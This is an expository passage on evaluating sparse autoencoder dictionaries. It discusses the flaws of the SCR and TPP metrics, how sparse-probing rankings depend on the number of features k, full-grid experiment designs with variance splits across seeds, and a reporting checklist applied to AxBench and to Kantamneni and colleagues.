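Spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) did badly in several of Chanin's tests. Both measure whether a dictionary isolates concepts, not how well it detects them. For SCR, a researcher trains a probe on data where two attributes always occur together, such as a profession and a gender. The researcher then switches off the N dictionary features most associated with the unwanted attribute and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears. For TPP, the researcher trains a probe for each of several related classes and switches off the N features whose removal most harms one probe. The score is how much more that probe's performance drops than the others'.

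Chanin trained four dictionaries on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them during training. With N = 500, both measures fell as training went on, as if the dictionaries were getting worse. With N = 10, the usual setting for SCR, SCR still fell for two of the four.

Chanin also used artificial activations built from 16,384 known feature directions, so it is possible to compute how well a dictionary recovers the true features. With N = 10 features switched off, a perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Among the trained dictionaries, the rank correlation between SCR and true quality reversed from +0.65 at N = 10 to −0.64 at N = 500. For TPP at N = 10, the correlation was −0.03. Chanin recommends avoiding both measures. The artificial data come mainly from one design, but the falling scores on a real model are consistent with these results.

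#### The ranking changes with the number of features

Sparse probing held up better, but the number of features, k, affected which dictionary looked best. On the artificial data, some tasks asked whether a single true feature was active, and others asked whether a combination of features was active, just as "the letter L" combines the capital and lowercase forms. The table gives the rank correlation between sparse probing accuracy and true quality. For the combined tasks here, the dictionary was large enough to have learned every feature involved.

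| Task | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One true feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Combination of true features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |

With 16 features, almost every trained dictionary scored above 0.99 on the single-feature tasks, so there was little difference to rank them by. A combined concept needs several dictionary features, but a test with k = 1 gives the classifier only one.

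On Gemma-2-2B, Chanin compared four versions of a Matryoshka dictionary that differed only in how many nested sizes each training step used. Their rankings by sparse probing at k = 1 and k = 10 had a correlation of −0.4. Two unrelated rankings of four items have a correlation that low or lower 38% of the time, so this isn't evidence of a real reversal. But when dictionaries are this similar, a lead at k = 1 is a poor guide to the ranking at k = 10. A study should therefore vary k or choose it on validation data.

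Chanin left AxBench out of the audit because it isn't specific to sparse autoencoders. Measuring AxBench's noise would require generating new texts for a sample of its concepts and recomputing every detector. At the price Wu and colleagues report, new training texts for 50 concepts at each of the four sites would cost about $1.60.

### Running a grid of defensible choices

After accounting for noise, a researcher can test how far a ranking depends on the choices behind it. The most informative design is a full grid. Before seeing any results, the researcher lists the defensible choices, such as three layers, three tuning budgets and three sources of concepts, and then runs every combination. The share of combinations in which one method beats another shows how robust its lead is.

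Some experiments already make it possible to count the configurations in which a method does well. In Sadeghi and Becker's sweep over layers, the mean difference was not among the best directions in any of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. Rumbelow's Exemplar Partitioning beat the SAE-A score in 5 of its 10 configurations and the bag of words in one. Reporting that it beat SAE-A in half of its configurations describes the method more accurately than reporting its best score alone.

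#### Why changing one thing at a time isn't enough

Starting from one standard setup and changing a single factor at a time takes fewer runs than testing every combination. With two options for each of three factors, a researcher would compare methods A and B in four setups instead of eight. This design misses interactions, where the effect of one choice depends on another.

| Layer | Tuning | Concepts | A's lead over B | Covered by changing one factor at a time? |
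|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | Light | Word-level | 0.014 | yes (standard setup) |
| Late | Light | Word-level | 0.010 | yes |
| Middle | Heavy | Word-level | 0.010 | yes |
| Middle | Light | Abstract | 0.010 | yes |
| Late | Heavy | Word-level | 0.006 | no |
| Middle | Heavy | Abstract | 0.006 | no |
| Late | Light | Abstract | −0.010 | no |
| Late | Heavy | Abstract | −0.014 | no |

The smaller design covers four setups, and method A wins in all of them. Each change reduces A's lead by 0.004, so a researcher would expect A to still lead by 0.002 after all three changes. Instead, A loses by 0.014, because late layers hurt it much more on abstract concepts than on word-level ones. Across the full grid, A wins in 75% of the setups, with an average lead of 0.004.

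Kantamneni and colleagues also changed one condition at a time when they made their datasets harder. Dictionary features might still help when several problems occur together, such as having only 20 training texts with a quarter of the labels wrong, but nothing in their results suggests this.

#### Splitting the variance

In the same grid, the choice of layer and concepts affects A's lead much more than tuning does. Measured in thousandths of AUROC, the eight leads have a variance of 92. A's average lead is 10 at the middle layer and −2 at the late one. Replacing each lead with the average for its layer leaves a variance of 36, so the layer accounts for 36/92, or 39%. The concepts also account for 39% and tuning for 4%. The remaining 17% comes from the interaction between layer and concepts, which the design with fewer runs can't detect. A researcher with these results should next test more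 concepts and layers rather than tune further.

Real grids also need repeated runs with different seeds, because otherwise noise will look like an effect of the choices. Chanin trained each of the four similar Matryoshka dictionaries from three seeds and scored each run at nine stages of training. The table shows how the variance in each score divides among the three factors.

| Score | Dictionary design | Training seed | Stage of training |
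|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| sae-probes, k = 16 | 17% | 21% | 62% |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 5% | 71% | 24% |
| Sparse probing, k = 10 | 15% | 45% | 40% |

In simulations with pure noise, the design accounted for more than 20% of the variance less than once in 1,000 tries. It exceeded that share for only 7 of the 34 scores that Chanin examined. For sparse probing at k = 1, the seed accounted for 14 times as much variance as the design, and a different dictionary scored best with each of the three seeds. The variance split is stronger evidence than the three different winners, which would occur 38% of the time if the winners were random.

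Three seeds give only a rough estimate of each share, and the last column includes real improvement during training as well as noise. The experiment also used a single layer and one language model, so it doesn't show how much layer choice would contribute.

#### Choosing what goes into the grid

The share of wins depends on which options the researcher includes. In the example with A and B, adding two more late layers that behave like the first would lower A's share from 75% to 63%, even though the methods are the same. The share is therefore not the probability that A is better. Publishing the options before the experiment and reporting the share separately for each layer and concept type makes it harder to skew the share by adding similar options, deliberately or not.

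Every concept list should be tested at every layer, because using a different list for each site, as AxBench does, mixes the effect of the layer with that of the concepts. Testing every layer adds little compute for methods that read activations, and a prompt needs to run only once per list and wording. If the full grid takes too much compute, a random sample of 60 combinations estimates a true share of 75% with a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

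### What to report

A reader can check a ranking only if the researchers publish enough about how they produced it. Seven items cover most of the errors that can change the order:

1. The data behind each choice, including the layer, the settings, the dictionary feature and the prompt. This exposes selection bias from choosing on test texts.
2. The number and range of settings tried for each method, which exposes unequal tuning.
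3. Scores at every layer, with a mark at the layer that validation chose. This exposes a lead that exists at only one depth.
4. Every method's score on every concept. This exposes a lead that comes from a few concepts, and it lets readers run paired tests and compute rank intervals.
5. The number of seeds and the spread between them, which exposes gaps no larger than the noise of a second run.
6. The source of the concepts and a reason for each exclusion. This exposes lists that suit one method, or that have lost one method's worst concepts.
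7. Variants that failed, which expose a winner picked from many attempts.

The tables below apply the list to two of the studies that have most influenced this comparison, starting with AxBench by Wu and colleagues.

| Item | What the AxBench paper discloses | What a reader can't recover from it |
|---|---|---|
| Data behind choices | Ten concepts for tuning, which overlap with the final 500; training texts for choosing SAE-A features | Which texts guided the wording of the prompt |
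| Settings tried | Lists of values for each trained method | Whether every combination ran; how many prompt wordings they tried |
| Scores by layer | Two layers per model | Scores at other layers; the same concepts at two layers |
| Scores by concept | Averages for each site and plots of ROC curves | The paired differences behind the t-test |
| Seeds | Three seeds for the experiment on the number of training texts | How much the main averages would change on a second run |
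| Concept source | Published feature descriptions for four dictionaries, up to 16,000 from each | How many of the descriptions are wrong |
| Failed variants | Weak methods such as PCA and input×gradient; a check on how they fitted PCA and LAT | Scores of the prompt wordings they dropped |

The entries for Kantamneni and colleagues have different gaps.

| Item | What the paper discloses | What a reader can't recover from it |
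|---|---|---|
| Data behind choices | Validation rules for each size of dataset; an admission that test scores guided the choice of dictionary and k | How SAE probes would have done if validation data had guided that choice |
| Settings tried | Ten per method, with their ranges | How the order would change with a larger budget |
| Scores by layer | A plot of the baselines at several layers | SAE probes at any other layer of Gemma-2-9B |
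| Scores by concept | Plots of the change on each dataset; numbers for 46 datasets in the pooling experiment | The exact paired differences in the main comparison |
| Seeds | Confidence intervals over datasets | How much of each gap comes from the random draw of training texts |
| Concept source | Names and sources of all 113 datasets | Which datasets they discarded and why; why 14 of the 60 datasets in the pooling experiment have no results |
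| Failed variants | Several pooling rules and thresholded features that did worse; early positive results that later disappeared | Results on each dataset for the dictionaries they dropped |

Both teams have published their code, and Wu and colleagues have also published their texts and concepts, so someone with enough computing time could rerun the experiments and fill in many of the missing scores. But rerunning the code can't show how many prompt wordings the researchers tried and deleted, or why they discarded a dataset, so they have to record this as they work.

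Of the missing results, per-concept scores would be the easiest to publish, since the files would be small enough to email. AxBench would need 24,000 numbers (12 methods on 2,000 concepts), and the main comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues would need 1,243 (five baselines and six SAE probes on 113 datasets).
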